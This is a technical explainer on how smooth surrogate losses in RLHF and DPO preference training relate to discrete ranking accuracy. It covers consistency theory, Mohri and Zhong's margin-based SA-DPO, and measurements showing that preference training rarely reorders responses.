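# When smooth relaxations of discrete objectives diverge from their targets in alignment training

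## Discrete objectives and the smooth functions that replace them

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, then use later stages of training to shape how it behaves, including what it answers, what it refuses and its tone. Nearly all of this training uses gradients. For each of the model's parameters (its billions of adjustable numbers), software computes how a tiny change would alter some score, then moves the parameter slightly in the direction that improves the score.

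Much of what alignment training aims at is discrete, which makes it hard to optimize by gradient descent. A model either gives the better of two responses the higher probability or doesn't, emits one word or another, and keeps a safety rule or breaks it. A tiny change to a parameter usually changes none of these outcomes, so the gradient gives no information about how to improve them. The standard solution is to train on a smooth function that resembles the discrete objective. Improving the smooth function tends to improve the discrete objective too, but the smooth score can also rise while the model's ranking of responses, choice of words or compliance with safety rules stays the same or gets worse.

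### How preference training works

The training data is usually a set of preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, and a person (or an AI model standing in for one) picks the better response. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, note that most public datasets either use one rater per pair or publish only the majority's choice, without showing how the votes were split.

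In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the pairs to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the approach to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as to recent machine learning. If r(y) is the score of response y, y⁺ the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one, training lowers the loss −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each response has a true quality and that the chance of people choosing one response over another is σ of the difference in quality.

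Developers then tune the language model (the "policy", in the field's vocabulary) to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If they maximize that score alone, the policy may exploit the reward model's errors, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, so they subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from which this stage began. With π(y) for the policy's probability of response y and π₀(y) for the reference model's, the quantity to maximize is

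r(y) − β · [log π(y) − log π₀(y)].

The bracketed term, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A larger β penalizes this divergence more heavily, keeping the policy closer to where it started.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, DPO, which drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The derivation starts from the fact that the penalized objective has an exact solution: the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Turn that equation around, and the difference in reward between two responses becomes a difference in log-probability ratios. Put the ratios into the reward model's loss in place of the rewards, and the result is a loss on the policy itself:

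−log σ( β · [ log π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ] ).

Training a policy directly on preference pairs looks like ordinary supervised learning. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove that exactly minimizing such a loss gives the same policy as fitting a reward model with that loss and then optimizing against it with a KL penalty. They also find that, on a fixed dataset, the loss generally pulls the policy toward the reference model differently than the KL penalty does.

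### Where the gradient disappears

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher probability, so a single pair scores 1 or 0. If the preferred response has log-probability −42.0 and the rejected one −41.5, the pair scores 0. An update that raises the preferred response to −41.9 narrows the gap, but the pair still scores 0. The score jumps to 1 when the preferred response overtakes the rejected one, and stays at 1 however much further ahead it gets. The derivative of the score is therefore zero everywhere except at a tie, where it does not exist. Sorting a longer list has the same problem because a sort is a series of comparisons. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2026), which presents two software libraries for this problem, lists rounding, comparison, indexing and sorting among the standard operations whose gradients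 are zero.

Sampling tokens causes a similar problem. A language model outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws one. A simple sampler lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, picks a random point, and returns the token whose segment contains it. A slight shift in the segment boundaries almost always leaves the point in the same token's segment, while a large enough shift switches the output to a different token. So although a reward model can score the finished text, no useful gradient runs from that score back through the drawn tokens to the probabilities. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes the usual response, giving the reward model a differentiable stand-in for the tokens.

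Safety rules are if-statements. For example, a reply might count as a violation if a classifier's toxicity score exceeds 0.5. Lowering the score from 0.9 to 0.8 makes the reply milder, but it is still a violation. *AlgoNet* (2019), which proposes smooth versions of ordinary algorithms, describes the same problem for programs in general. Gradients can flow through whichever branch the program takes, but the derivative with respect to the condition that determines the branch is zero, with a discontinuity where the condition flips.

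The order of two fixed responses is a deterministic function of the parameters, and its gradient is zero. Sampling is random, but the average reward over many draws changes smoothly as the probabilities change. If one token earns reward 1 and the other earns 0, the average reward is the probability of the first token, which is differentiable, although we can't differentiate through any single draw. The same is true of the rate at which sampled replies break a rule.

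### Relaxation and temperature

All three cases contain the step function 1[d > 0], which equals 1 when d is positive and 0 otherwise. The variable d can be the margin between two responses, the gap between two tokens' scores, or the distance to a rule's threshold. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives sigmoids, S-shaped curves like σ, as the standard continuous replacement. The usual form is σ(d/τ), where τ is a positive number called the temperature.

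A smooth function that replaces a discrete operation in this way is a relaxation. Paulus and colleagues say a relaxation should be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, have no long flat stretches, and turn back into the original operation as τ falls to zero. The second and third requirements are hard to satisfy together. Paulus and colleagues estimate that the logistic curve rises almost entirely within a band about 10τ wide. At τ = 1 that band runs from −5 to 5, so most pairs get a usable gradient, but a narrow win by 0.5 counts for only 0.62 of a win. At τ = 0.1 the same win counts for 0.993, but the band shrinks to between −0.5 and 0.5. For a pair that the model loses by 3, the slope is about 0.045 at τ = 1 and about 10⁻¹² at τ = 0.1, which is effectively zero, like the slope of the step function.

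Some papers divide the margin by a temperature τ, so low values make the curve sharp, while others multiply it by an inverse temperature, so high values make it sharp. In *Learning with Differentiable Algorithms* (2022), for example, the sigmoid becomes the step function at infinite inverse temperature. DPO's β is a multiplier inside σ, so a high β makes the loss sharper. It also holds the policy closer to the reference model, because with a large multiplier a small shift in log-probabilities is enough to make the loss small. Neither τ nor β is the temperature that chatbot users adjust, which controls how random the sampled words are. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (Huijben, Kool and colleagues, 2022) uses separate symbols for the randomness of the distribution and the amount of relaxation.

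A surrogate is any objective that training optimizes in place of the intended one. A relaxed objective is one kind of surrogate. Another kind comes from classification, where the discrete objective is the 0-1 loss, the count of wrong answers. *Supervised Classification* (2017) describes the common practice of choosing a convex function (a bowl-shaped one, easy to minimize) that lies above the 0-1 loss everywhere, so the error count can never exceed the function's value. Tang and colleagues show that DPO's logistic loss is a surrogate of this kind, as are the losses of the related methods IPO and SLiC.

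### Two policies and ten pairs

A relaxation can reverse a comparison between two policies, as in this invented example with ten preference pairs. Policy A ranks six pairs correctly, each by a margin of 3, and four incorrectly, each by 1. Policy B ranks eight correctly, each by 0.5, and two incorrectly, each by 3. The smooth count is the sum of σ(d/τ) over the ten pairs.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Higher |
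|---|---|---|---|
| True count of correct pairs | 6 | 8 | B |
| Smooth count, τ = 1 | 6.8 | 5.1 | A |
| Smooth count, τ = 0.1 | 6.0 | 7.9 | B |

At τ = 1, B's eight narrow wins count for only about five points, while A's four narrow losses add about one point to its score. If training could reach either policy, it would favor A, which orders fewer pairs correctly, and the reported score would rise as it did so. The ranking of the two policies flips at a temperature of about 0.39, but the training curve doesn't show where this happens.

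σ(d/τ) is exactly the probability that a margin d stays positive after logistic noise of scale τ is added to it. If margins on fresh data vary by about as much as this noise does at τ = 1, A's wide wins are more likely to hold than B's narrow ones, and the τ = 1 figure of 6.8 against 5.1 is a sensible forecast. But it is the wrong figure for someone who wants the count on these ten pairs.

The logistic loss also favours A. Summed over the ten pairs, −log σ(d) is 5.5 for A and 9.9 for B, and raising β does not correct the order. As β grows, the loss on a correctly ranked pair goes to zero and the loss on a wrongly ranked pair approaches β times the size of the error. The total is then about 4β for A, which has four errors of 1, and about 6β for B, which has two errors of 3. A has the lower loss at every positive β. The loss divided by log 2 is still an upper bound on the error count (8.0 against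 4 for A, 14.3 against 2 for B), but the bound is too loose to put the two policies in the right order. Lowering τ recovers the step function, whereas raising β only makes the penalty on the size of each error steeper. A separate body of statistical theory, on consistency, covers when minimizing such a loss over all possible scoring functions still yields the right order.

### Three errors, and a reward model that is wrong

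A relaxation can be inaccurate in several ways, which don't always occur together. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, "yes" with probability p and "no" otherwise. "Yes" earns reward 1 and "no" earns 0, so the average reward is p. To get a gradient through the choice, a developer feeds the scorer a blend of p parts "yes" and 1 − p parts "no", and the scorer returns a smooth function g(p). On pure tokens, g matches the real rewards, so g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. Between those points, g could take almost any value because the scorer was not trained on blends.

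Suppose the true average reward is p and the surrogate is g(p) = p². At p = 0.2, the surrogate has the wrong value (0.04 instead of 0.2) and a biased gradient (0.4 instead of 1). Training starts slowly as a result, but it still ends in the right place because both functions peak at p = 1. Now suppose g(p) = 3p − 2p². This surrogate peaks at p = 0.75 with a value of 1.125, which is more than any real token can earn. The shifted optimum is the error that does lasting harm, because a training run that reaches the peak stays there, with the model answering "no" a quarter of the time.

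Wrong values are common in practice and often harmless. In an example from Paulus and colleagues, the maximum of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 relaxes to 0.78. Their default for "all of these conditions hold" multiplies the soft truth values, so ten conditions at 0.9 each give 0.35, although every one of them would pass a threshold of 0.5. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) relax random sampling in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. They point out that their training objective is not a valid bound on the quantity of interest when the samples aren't discrete, but optimizing it with a falling temperature still lowered the real bound on validation and test data. This result comes from small image models, so it shows only that a wrong value doesn't necessarily shift the optimum.

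Huijben and colleagues show that the Gumbel-softmax gradient is an unbiased estimate for the relaxed objective but a biased one for the discrete objective. Lower temperatures tend to reduce this bias but increase the estimate's variance from sample to sample. The bias also depends on how widely the model spreads its probability over tokens. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* reports that the gradient becomes unreliable as this spread widens, because the blend of tokens then lies far from any real token.

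The rewards of real tokens, taken as correct so far, may be wrong. If people prefer "no" but the reward model gives "yes" the reward of 1, even a perfect relaxation trains the model toward the wrong answer, and lowering the temperature makes the relaxation match the mistaken reward more closely. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes the learned reward model as itself a surrogate for an unknown human reward. A relaxed objective in RLHF is therefore a surrogate for another surrogate. Relaxation error is the disagreement between the smooth and discrete versions of the same scorer, and it can be measured without human judgements by subtracting the score of the real tokens from the score of the blend. Reward-model error is the disagreement between that scorer and people, and measuring it requires new human judgements.

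### The policy gradient

For sampled outputs there is an alternative that needs no relaxation. The average reward is a sum over all possible responses of π(y) · R(y), where R(y) is the reward of a finished response. Only π depends on the parameters θ. Since the gradient of π(y) equals π(y) times the gradient of log π(y), the sum turns back into an average over samples:

∇θ E[R(y)] = E[ R(y) · ∇θ log π(y) ].

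The policy gradient method, also known as REINFORCE or the score-function estimator, samples a response, scores it with R, and raises its log-probability in proportion to the score. It does not differentiate R, so R can be a reward model, a program that checks a rule, or a person. In its basic form, the estimator is unbiased.

This estimator is also noisy. In the yes-or-no example at p = 0.2, it gives a slope of 5 in a fifth of the draws and 0 in the rest. The average is exactly 1, the true slope, but the standard deviation is 2. Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces the noise without changing the average. With the mean reward of 0.2 as the baseline, the standard deviation falls to 1.5. Real responses run to hundreds of tokens, and Jang and colleagues report that the variance grows linearly with the dimension of the sampled vector, which makes learning slow. Huijben and colleagues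 warn that the variance can make the basic estimator useless in practice. RLHF commonly uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method derived from this estimator that limits how far each update can move the policy. Chen and colleagues say PPO is used because sampling is not differentiable. Other methods accept some bias to reduce the noise. One is the straight-through estimator, which keeps the discrete choice in the forward computation and uses a smooth function's gradient in the backward one.

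The policy gradient handles sampled tokens and the rate at which sampled replies break a rule, but not the order of responses in a fixed dataset. The dataset supplies both responses in advance, so there are no samples to average over, and the count of correctly ordered pairs still has zero gradient. Training on fixed pairs therefore requires a surrogate, which in most preference training is the logistic loss.

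## What the pairwise logistic loss guarantees about ranking

For one preference pair, let u be the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one. In a reward model the score is the network's output. In DPO it is β times the log-probability ratio between policy and reference model, so a positive u doesn't always mean that the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability. The 0-1 ranking loss equals 1 if u ≤ 0 and 0 if u > 0, and its average over pairs is the error rate. Training replaces it with the logistic surrogate

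Φ(u) = log(1 + exp(−βu)),

which is −log σ(βu) in another form. Reward models usually have β = 1. For DPO, the β in this formula is the one already in the score, and it should appear only once.

What a low average loss guarantees depends on the baseline it is compared with. If the loss is close to zero, nearly all pairs must be in the right order. The guarantee is somewhat weaker if the loss is only close to the lowest that any function could reach, and there may be no guarantee if it is only close to the lowest that a given kind of network can reach.

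### A loss close to zero

If a model ties a pair or gets it backwards, u ≤ 0, so exp(−βu) is at least 1 and Φ(u) is at least ln 2, about 0.693. Every such pair adds at least 0.693 to the total loss, and no pair adds less than zero. Averaging over the pairs gives

error rate ≤ average loss / ln 2.

This holds for every model, every dataset and every positive β. With an average loss of 0.1, the model misorders at most 14% of the pairs. On 1,000 pairs, an average loss below 0.00069 means it misorders none.

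The bound is much less useful when raters disagree. If 70% of raters prefer the first of two responses, any fixed order contradicts at least 30% of their votes. The average loss, 0.7Φ(u) + 0.3Φ(−u), has a minimum of 0.611 at βu = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. At that point the bound allows an error rate of 88%, although the true rate is 30%. With noisy labels, the excess loss, meaning the loss minus its lowest possible value, is more informative.

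### A loss close to the best that any function could reach

In the 70–30 example, a model that ties or reverses the pair has a loss of at least 0.693, so any model within 0.082 of the minimum must rank the pair as the majority does. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, call a loss classification-calibrated if such a gap exists for every split other than 50–50. They prove that for these losses, the excess error is at most a function of the excess loss that goes to zero as the excess loss does. The error rate therefore approaches its minimum as the loss approaches its own, a property called consistency. For the logistic loss, their formula implies that the excess error is at most the square root of twice the excess loss, so an excess loss of 0.005 puts the error rate within 10 percentage points of its minimum.

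The theorem concerns yes-or-no classification. It carries over to preference data if each prompt has a single pair of responses, because a function can then set u freely for every pair. With three responses A, B and C, the margin of A over C has to equal the margin of A over B plus that of B over C. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010), in *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms*, prove that this constraint makes the usual convex pairwise losses inconsistent, even when the data contain little noise. These invented votes satisfy their definition of low noise:

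| Comparison | Votes for the first | Votes for the second |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 5 | 0 |
| A against C | 10 | 4 |
| B against C | 1 | 0 |

The order A, B, C contradicts four of the 20 votes, which is the fewest possible. But the logistic loss with β = 1 is lowest when A scores 1.16 above C and C scores 0.70 above B, which gives the order A, C, B and contradicts five votes. The five unanimous votes for A over B push B's score far down, while the split vote between A and C keeps C fairly close to A. The single vote for B over C is not enough to raise B above C. More data in the same proportions would not correct the order, since these scores already minimize the loss exactly.

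Switching to another convex loss would not solve the problem in general. In *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking*, Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari (2012) prove that no convex surrogate is consistent for counting misordered pairs among three or more items. Their counterexample has exactly two best orders, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. If a convex loss is near its minimum at two sets of scores, one giving each order, it is also near its minimum at every weighted average of them. Items 1 and 2 tie at one of these averages, and breaking the tie in favor of item 2 gives 3-2-1, which is not one of the best orders.

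These results depend on preferences that don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. If raters' choices do follow it, the logistic loss is lowest when the score differences match the differences in true quality (up to the factor β), so the scores rank the items correctly. *The asymptotics of ranking algorithms* (2012) also gives consistent and tractable methods when the data contain complete preferences. Usunier and Calauzènes show in *On ranking via sorting by estimated expected utility* that when predicting a value for each item by regression is inconsistent, any consistent surrogate has non-trivial local minima on some data, so training could get stuck.

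### A loss close to the best that a given network could reach

All of these results allow the scoring function to be any function at all. A real network has a fixed architecture and often bounded weights. The inequality from Bartlett and colleagues still applies to it, but measures its loss against the best function of any kind, which the network may be unable to approach. *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024) describes an alternative that measures both quantities against the best model in a chosen set H:

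excess error within H ≤ Γ(excess loss within H).

Here Γ is a non-decreasing function, and the bound is useful if Γ is small when the excess loss is small. The full version adds to each side a "minimizability gap", the extra loss from using one model for all pairs instead of the best model for each pair. With only one pair, both gaps are zero.

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, apply this framework to reward models and DPO. Their Theorem 4.3 extends a negative result from Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *H-Consistency Bounds for Pairwise Misranking Loss Surrogates*. The theorem makes three assumptions about H:

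- H contains the zero function, which gives every response a score of 0.
- For any pair, H contains models that produce either order. The paper's name for this is regularity.
- For any ε > 0, however small, there is a pair whose scores no model in H can separate by ε or more. The paper calls this equicontinuity, and its definition is weaker than the standard one.

The proof works as follows when β = 1, ε = 0.01, and the data consist of one such inseparable pair that always has the same label. Some model in H orders the pair correctly, so the lowest possible error rate is 0. The zero function has a loss of Φ(0) = 0.6931, and no model in H can have a loss below Φ(0.01) = 0.6882, so the zero function's excess loss is at most 0.005.

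The zero function also ties the two responses. Mohri and Zhong's convention resolves a tie in favor of whichever response comes first in the pair, and they choose the label that makes this wrong. The zero function's error rate is therefore 1, so Γ(0.005) must be at least 1. Repeating the argument with smaller ε brings the excess loss down to zero while the error rate stays at 1. If Γ is continuous at zero, it must be at least 1 everywhere, so the bound can't rule out any error rate between 0 and 1.

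### What the theorem shows

The result doesn't depend on counting a tie as a full error. If a tie counted as half an error, the same argument would still give a bound of at least 1/2, as *Ranking with Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) finds in a related setting. Regularity also guarantees that some model puts the pair in the wrong order, which gives an error rate of 1 without any tie. That model's margin must be smaller than ε, so its excess loss is at most Φ(−ε) − Φ(ε) = βε, or 0.01 in the example.

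The assumption about inseparable pairs is harder to accept for language models. It requires a single limit on separation that holds for every model in H. Mohri and Zhong argue that language models satisfy it because they are continuous, but the continuity of each model doesn't guarantee a shared limit. *Ranking with Abstention* establishes one for networks with bounded weights, or more generally for networks that share a cap on how fast the output can change with the input. If H also contains scaled-up copies of its models, as Mohri and Zhong assume elsewhere in their paper, then for any pair and any amount, some model can separate the pair by that much, and the assumption fails.

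The result also fails, strictly speaking, on a finite set of texts. Some pair is the hardest to separate, but by regularity its largest achievable margin ε₀ is above zero. A weaker result still holds, namely that no bound can guarantee anything until the excess loss falls below roughly βε₀/2. With β = 0.1 and ε₀ = 0.01, this threshold is 0.0005, which is small enough that the problem could still matter in practice.

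The theorem also considers the worst case over datasets. It shows that no guarantee holds for every distribution of pairs, using a distribution that contains only one almost inseparable pair. If such pairs make up 2% of a dataset, misordering all of them lowers ranking accuracy by two percentage points. Many would be near-synonyms whose order hardly matters, but two responses that differ only by a "not" can have opposite meanings. Networks without a useful bound can still rank well. In *Ranking with Abstention*, Mao and colleagues trained an image network with an exponential pairwise loss to order CIFAR-10 pictures by class label. It misordered 8.33% of the test pairs. Letting it abstain on close pairs, with a penalty of 0.1 per abstention, lowered the average loss only to 8.25%, a difference within the variation between runs.

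The ln 2 bound implies that the error rate goes to zero as the pairwise logistic loss goes to zero, whatever the model class. Mohri and Zhong write in their abstract that minimizing the surrogate loss "to zero can leave the true ranking error arbitrarily high", which is false for the loss itself. The zero function in their proof has a loss of 0.693, and the bound allows an error rate of 100% at that value, so the proof is consistent with the bound. Their paper also contains a more general form of the bound and a theorem that, on finite, separable data, the ranking error goes to zero as the logistic loss does.

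The proof shows only that the excess loss within a restricted class can approach zero while the ranking error stays at 1. A loss curve that has levelled off is therefore no evidence of correct ordering, even if the model could not have reached a lower loss. The value at which the loss levels off does give developers information about the ranking error, through the ln 2 bound.

### Requiring a margin

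Mohri and Zhong address this by requiring a gap between the two scores. They first consider classes in which every model separates the scores in every pair by at least γ. The excess error is then at most the excess loss divided by Φ(−γ) − Φ(γ), and for the logistic loss this difference is βγ. With β = 0.1 and γ = 1, an excess loss of 0.01 allows an excess error of up to 0.1.

Hardly any continuous network belongs to such a class, as they acknowledge. If a model prefers one response for some prompts and the other response for others, then along a continuous path between those prompts the score difference must pass through zero. They therefore move the requirement into the loss, replacing Φ(u) with Φ(u − γ). A misordered pair now has a loss of at least Φ(−γ), which gives

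error rate ≤ average shifted loss / Φ(−γ).

Setting γ = 0 recovers the ln 2 bound. In training, the shift keeps the gradient larger on pairs that the model already orders correctly by a small amount. At β = 1 and u = 1, the slope of the loss has magnitude 0.27 without the shift and 0.50 with γ = 1.

Mohri and Zhong describe the margin as necessary for consistency, but the soft version doesn't fix the example that motivated it. Their bound for the shifted loss includes an extra term, the approximation gap, for margins that the class can't reach. For a pair that no model can separate by 0.01, with β = 1 and γ = 1, this term is at least 0.994. The bound on the error is then close to or above 1, so it is almost as uninformative as before. A margin doesn't solve the three-response problem either. Duchi and colleagues prove that convex losses with margins are also inconsistent, and their argument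 covers the vote table above. No fixed margin added to the logistic loss would make its minimum give the order A, B, C.

A uniform margin has a more practical drawback, because it pushes the model to separate two responses that mean the same thing. Structure-Aware DPO (SA-DPO), the method that Mohri and Zhong propose, scales the margin by how different the responses are. With u for the DPO score difference and λ for the scaling factor, its loss on a pair is

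−log σ( u − λ · distance(y⁺, y⁻) ).

In the main experiments the distance is one minus the cosine similarity of the two responses' embeddings, vectors that a separate network computes to represent meaning. For code, the paper suggests edit distance. The accompanying theorem applies to a slightly different objective from the SA-DPO formula, one that also divides each pair's loss by Φ(−margin).

### Margins that the model cannot reach

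Suppose no model in the class can separate a pair by more than K. If γ is larger than K, even a model that orders every pair correctly with the full margin K has a substantial shifted loss. Mohri and Zhong measure this with the ratio Φ(K − γ)/Φ(−γ), which they call the margin-capacity profile. This ratio is also the shifted bound's upper limit on such a model's error rate.

They use the profile to rank losses by their tails, or how fast they grow as a pair gets further out of order. The logistic loss grows linearly. The squared hinge, max(0, 1 − u)², grows quadratically, much like the squared loss in IPO, and the cubic hinge grows faster still. For K = 2, γ = 4 and β = 1, the profile is 0.53 for the logistic loss, 0.36 for the squared hinge and 0.22 for the cubic hinge. For losses that level off, the profile approaches 1 as the margin grows.

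This ordering applies only to the bounds, since the model in the example makes no ranking errors under any of the three losses. The margin loosens the bound here, since the logistic bound for the same model is 18% with γ = 0. But a larger margin also reduces the contribution of incomplete training to the full bound, so the best margin depends on K and on how far training has progressed.

Steeper tails can also make a surrogate a worse measure of the number of errors. In the earlier ten-pair example, the logistic loss was already lower for Policy A, with four small errors, than for Policy B, with two large ones. The cubic hinge totals are 32 for A and 129 for B, so the large errors dominate even more. This is a particular concern if some of them are mislabelled pairs.

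### Experiments with SA-DPO

Mohri and Zhong ran two controlled tests and two larger comparisons, each with five runs per method. All used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

The first controlled test fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 100 synthetic pairs of near-identical responses. Standard DPO ended with a loss of 0.1695 and SA-DPO with 0.003. Mohri and Zhong attribute the difference to SA-DPO relaxing its margin on synonyms, while DPO stalls trying to enforce one. But standard DPO has no margin to relax, and subtracting a positive margin can only raise the loss for a given pair of scores. The average separation between the synonyms was about 1.70 under DPO and 6.32 under SA-DPO, so SA-DPO reached its lower loss by pulling the synonyms further apart, which it was supposed to prevent.

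The second controlled test compared tails on Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference data, with a margin of 1.0 and a small LoRA rank to limit the model's capacity. After 550 steps, ranking accuracy was 71.6% for DPO, 94.5% for IPO and 99.7% for the cubic hinge, which is the predicted order. But human preference labels are noisy, so 99.7% agreement looks more like a close fit to the training pairs than accuracy on new ones. The paper doesn't specify which pairs this figure comes from.

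The two larger comparisons included SimPO, a DPO variant with a fixed margin and no reference model. One used a compressed Llama-3-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on 20,000 examples from UltraFeedback, and the other used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on Argilla's DPO-Mix-7k. Mohri and Zhong chose SimPO's margin of 0.7 by searching on validation data, then set λ to about 3.4 so that SA-DPO's average margin would match it. They split the test pairs into "distinct" and "ambiguous" halves at the median semantic distance.

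| Ranking accuracy on test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, distinct | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| UltraFeedback, ambiguous | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| UltraFeedback, most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| DPO-Mix-7k, distinct | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| DPO-Mix-7k, ambiguous | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

SA-DPO scored about two points higher than DPO and one point higher than SimPO on each half of the data. The standard deviation between runs was 0.6 points or less, so these differences are probably real. On the most ambiguous fifth, SA-DPO scored 11 points higher than DPO. This is a little odd, because SA-DPO's margins are smallest there and its loss is closest to DPO's. Perhaps training with larger margins on distinct pairs also helped the model on ambiguous ones.

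The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scaling by distance. SimPO differs from SA-DPO in its margin, but it also has no reference model. The comparison also doesn't include DPO with a fixed margin of 0.7, so some or all of the improvement over DPO could come from having any margin.

Mohri and Zhong also compared text generated by the Qwen models. On 200 held-out prompts in the style of MT-Bench, a set of conversational test questions, SA-DPO won 58.5% of head-to-head comparisons with standard DPO. The figure appears in the abstract right after the claim that SA-DPO outperforms both DPO and SimPO, but SimPO was not part of this comparison. With 200 prompts, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 52% to 65%. The judge was PairRM, a model trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer, so the win rate could partly reflect that model's errors.

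## Why DPO can lower its loss without reordering the responses

A low pairwise loss guarantees the right order only for the score inside the loss, and DPO's score is relative to the reference model. Write m for the policy's margin on a pair, log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻), and m₀ for the reference model's margin, log π₀(y⁺) − log π₀(y⁻). Rearranging the four log-probabilities in the DPO loss gives

log(1 + exp(−β(m − m₀))).

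Ranking accuracy depends on the sign of m, while the loss depends on m − m₀, the amount by which the policy favors the preferred response more than the reference model does. The reference model is frozen, so training changes only m. If the reference model favors the rejected response, m₀ is negative, and training can lower the loss a great deal while m is still negative and the policy still ranks the pair incorrectly.

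### A pair that starts 50 nats behind

Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 50 nats higher (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm). That isn't an extreme case, because log-probabilities add up over tokens. An average difference of a quarter of a nat per token produces it in 200 tokens. Training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so m = −50 and the loss is log 2. With β = 0.1, the pair then goes through these stages:

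| Policy's margin m | Loss | Gradient weight | More probable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.693 | 0.500 | Rejected |
| −40 | 0.313 | 0.269 | Rejected |
| −25 | 0.079 | 0.076 | Rejected |
| −10 | 0.018 | 0.018 | Rejected |
| 0 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | Tied |

When the policy has closed half the gap, the loss has fallen by 89%, but the rejected response is still about 70 billion times as probable as the preferred one. Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, the policy orders a pair correctly exactly when the pair's loss is at most log(1 + exp(βm₀)). For large reference errors, this threshold shrinks exponentially as the error grows.

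The gradient weight in the table, σ(−β(m − m₀)), scales the pair's contribution to each update. By the time the two responses are tied, the weight has fallen by a factor of about 75. It never reaches zero, so the pair could still flip, but training may well end first.

The loss can also rise while a pair stays correctly ordered. Suppose the reference model orders a pair correctly by 50 nats. If the policy's margin falls to 40 nats, the loss rises to 1.31, though the order is still right. This loss is higher than that of the first pair at its halfway point, when that pair is still incorrectly ordered.

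The ln 2 bound still holds for DPO, but it bounds the share of pairs with m − m₀ ≤ 0. Chen and colleagues call the share with m − m₀ > 0 reward accuracy and distinguish it from ranking accuracy, the share with m > 0. The two can differ widely. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, cite earlier work in which m − m₀ and m gave the same order for only about half of pairs after DPO training.

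### β as a temperature

β acts as a temperature in the exact solution of the RLHF objective, where it divides the reward, but as an inverse temperature in the DPO loss, where it multiplies the margin. The terminology follows the first role, as when *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) calls β the "preference temperature".

Increasing β sharpens the DPO loss but doesn't turn it into a count of correctly ordered pairs. Let m be the policy's log-probability margin for the preferred response over the rejected one, and let m₀ be the reference model's margin. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that as β grows, the loss divided by β approaches max(0, m₀ − m). This limit is zero once the policy's margin reaches the reference model's, even if both models order the pair incorrectly. The relaxation σ(d/τ) recovers the true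 count at low τ because its curve is centered on zero. DPO's curve is centered on m₀, so the loss measures improvement over the reference model at any β.

A smaller β does make the threshold easier to reach. The 50-nat pair flips at a loss of 0.474 when β = 0.01, but only at about 2 × 10⁻²² when β = 1. Whether a perfectly trained policy would get that far depends on how strongly people prefer the better response. If a share α of raters prefer it and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, Chen and colleagues show that the ideal policy's margin is

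m₀ + (1/β) · log(α/(1 − α)).

Suppose the reference model favors the rejected response by 100 to 1, so that m₀ = −4.6, and 70% of raters prefer the other response. At β = 0.1, the second term, log(0.7/0.3)/β, is 8.5, and the ideal policy favors the preferred response by 48 to 1. At β = 0.5, the second term is only 1.7, and the ideal policy still favors the rejected response by 18 to 1. The ideal policy favors the preferred response only when β is below about 0.18.

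For the 50-nat pair with the same raters, β would have to be below 0.017 for the ideal policy to rank the responses correctly. At β = 0.1 the ideal margin is −41.5, so even perfect training leaves the pair in the wrong order. This is an intended effect of the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the reference model and so preserves some of that model's preferences.

IPO, the variant with a squared loss, can also lower its loss without reordering the responses. Its loss is zero when m exceeds m₀ by a fixed amount, which is 5 nats if its regularization parameter is 0.1. A pair that starts at m = −50 therefore reaches zero loss at m = −45.

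### Measurements of ranking accuracy

Chen and colleagues found that preference training does little to reorder responses. They took 1,000 examples from each of six preference datasets and computed the probabilities that open models assign to the responses. The preference-tuned models included Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT, Tulu 2 7B DPO and Zephyr 7B DPO. On most of the datasets, these models had a ranking accuracy below 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

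There were exceptions in both directions. Zephyr reached 95% accuracy after length normalization on a synthetic dataset of GPT-J responses. Accuracies on UltraFeedback were under 4%, but a model had to put four responses in exactly the right order, which random guessing achieves about 4% of the time.

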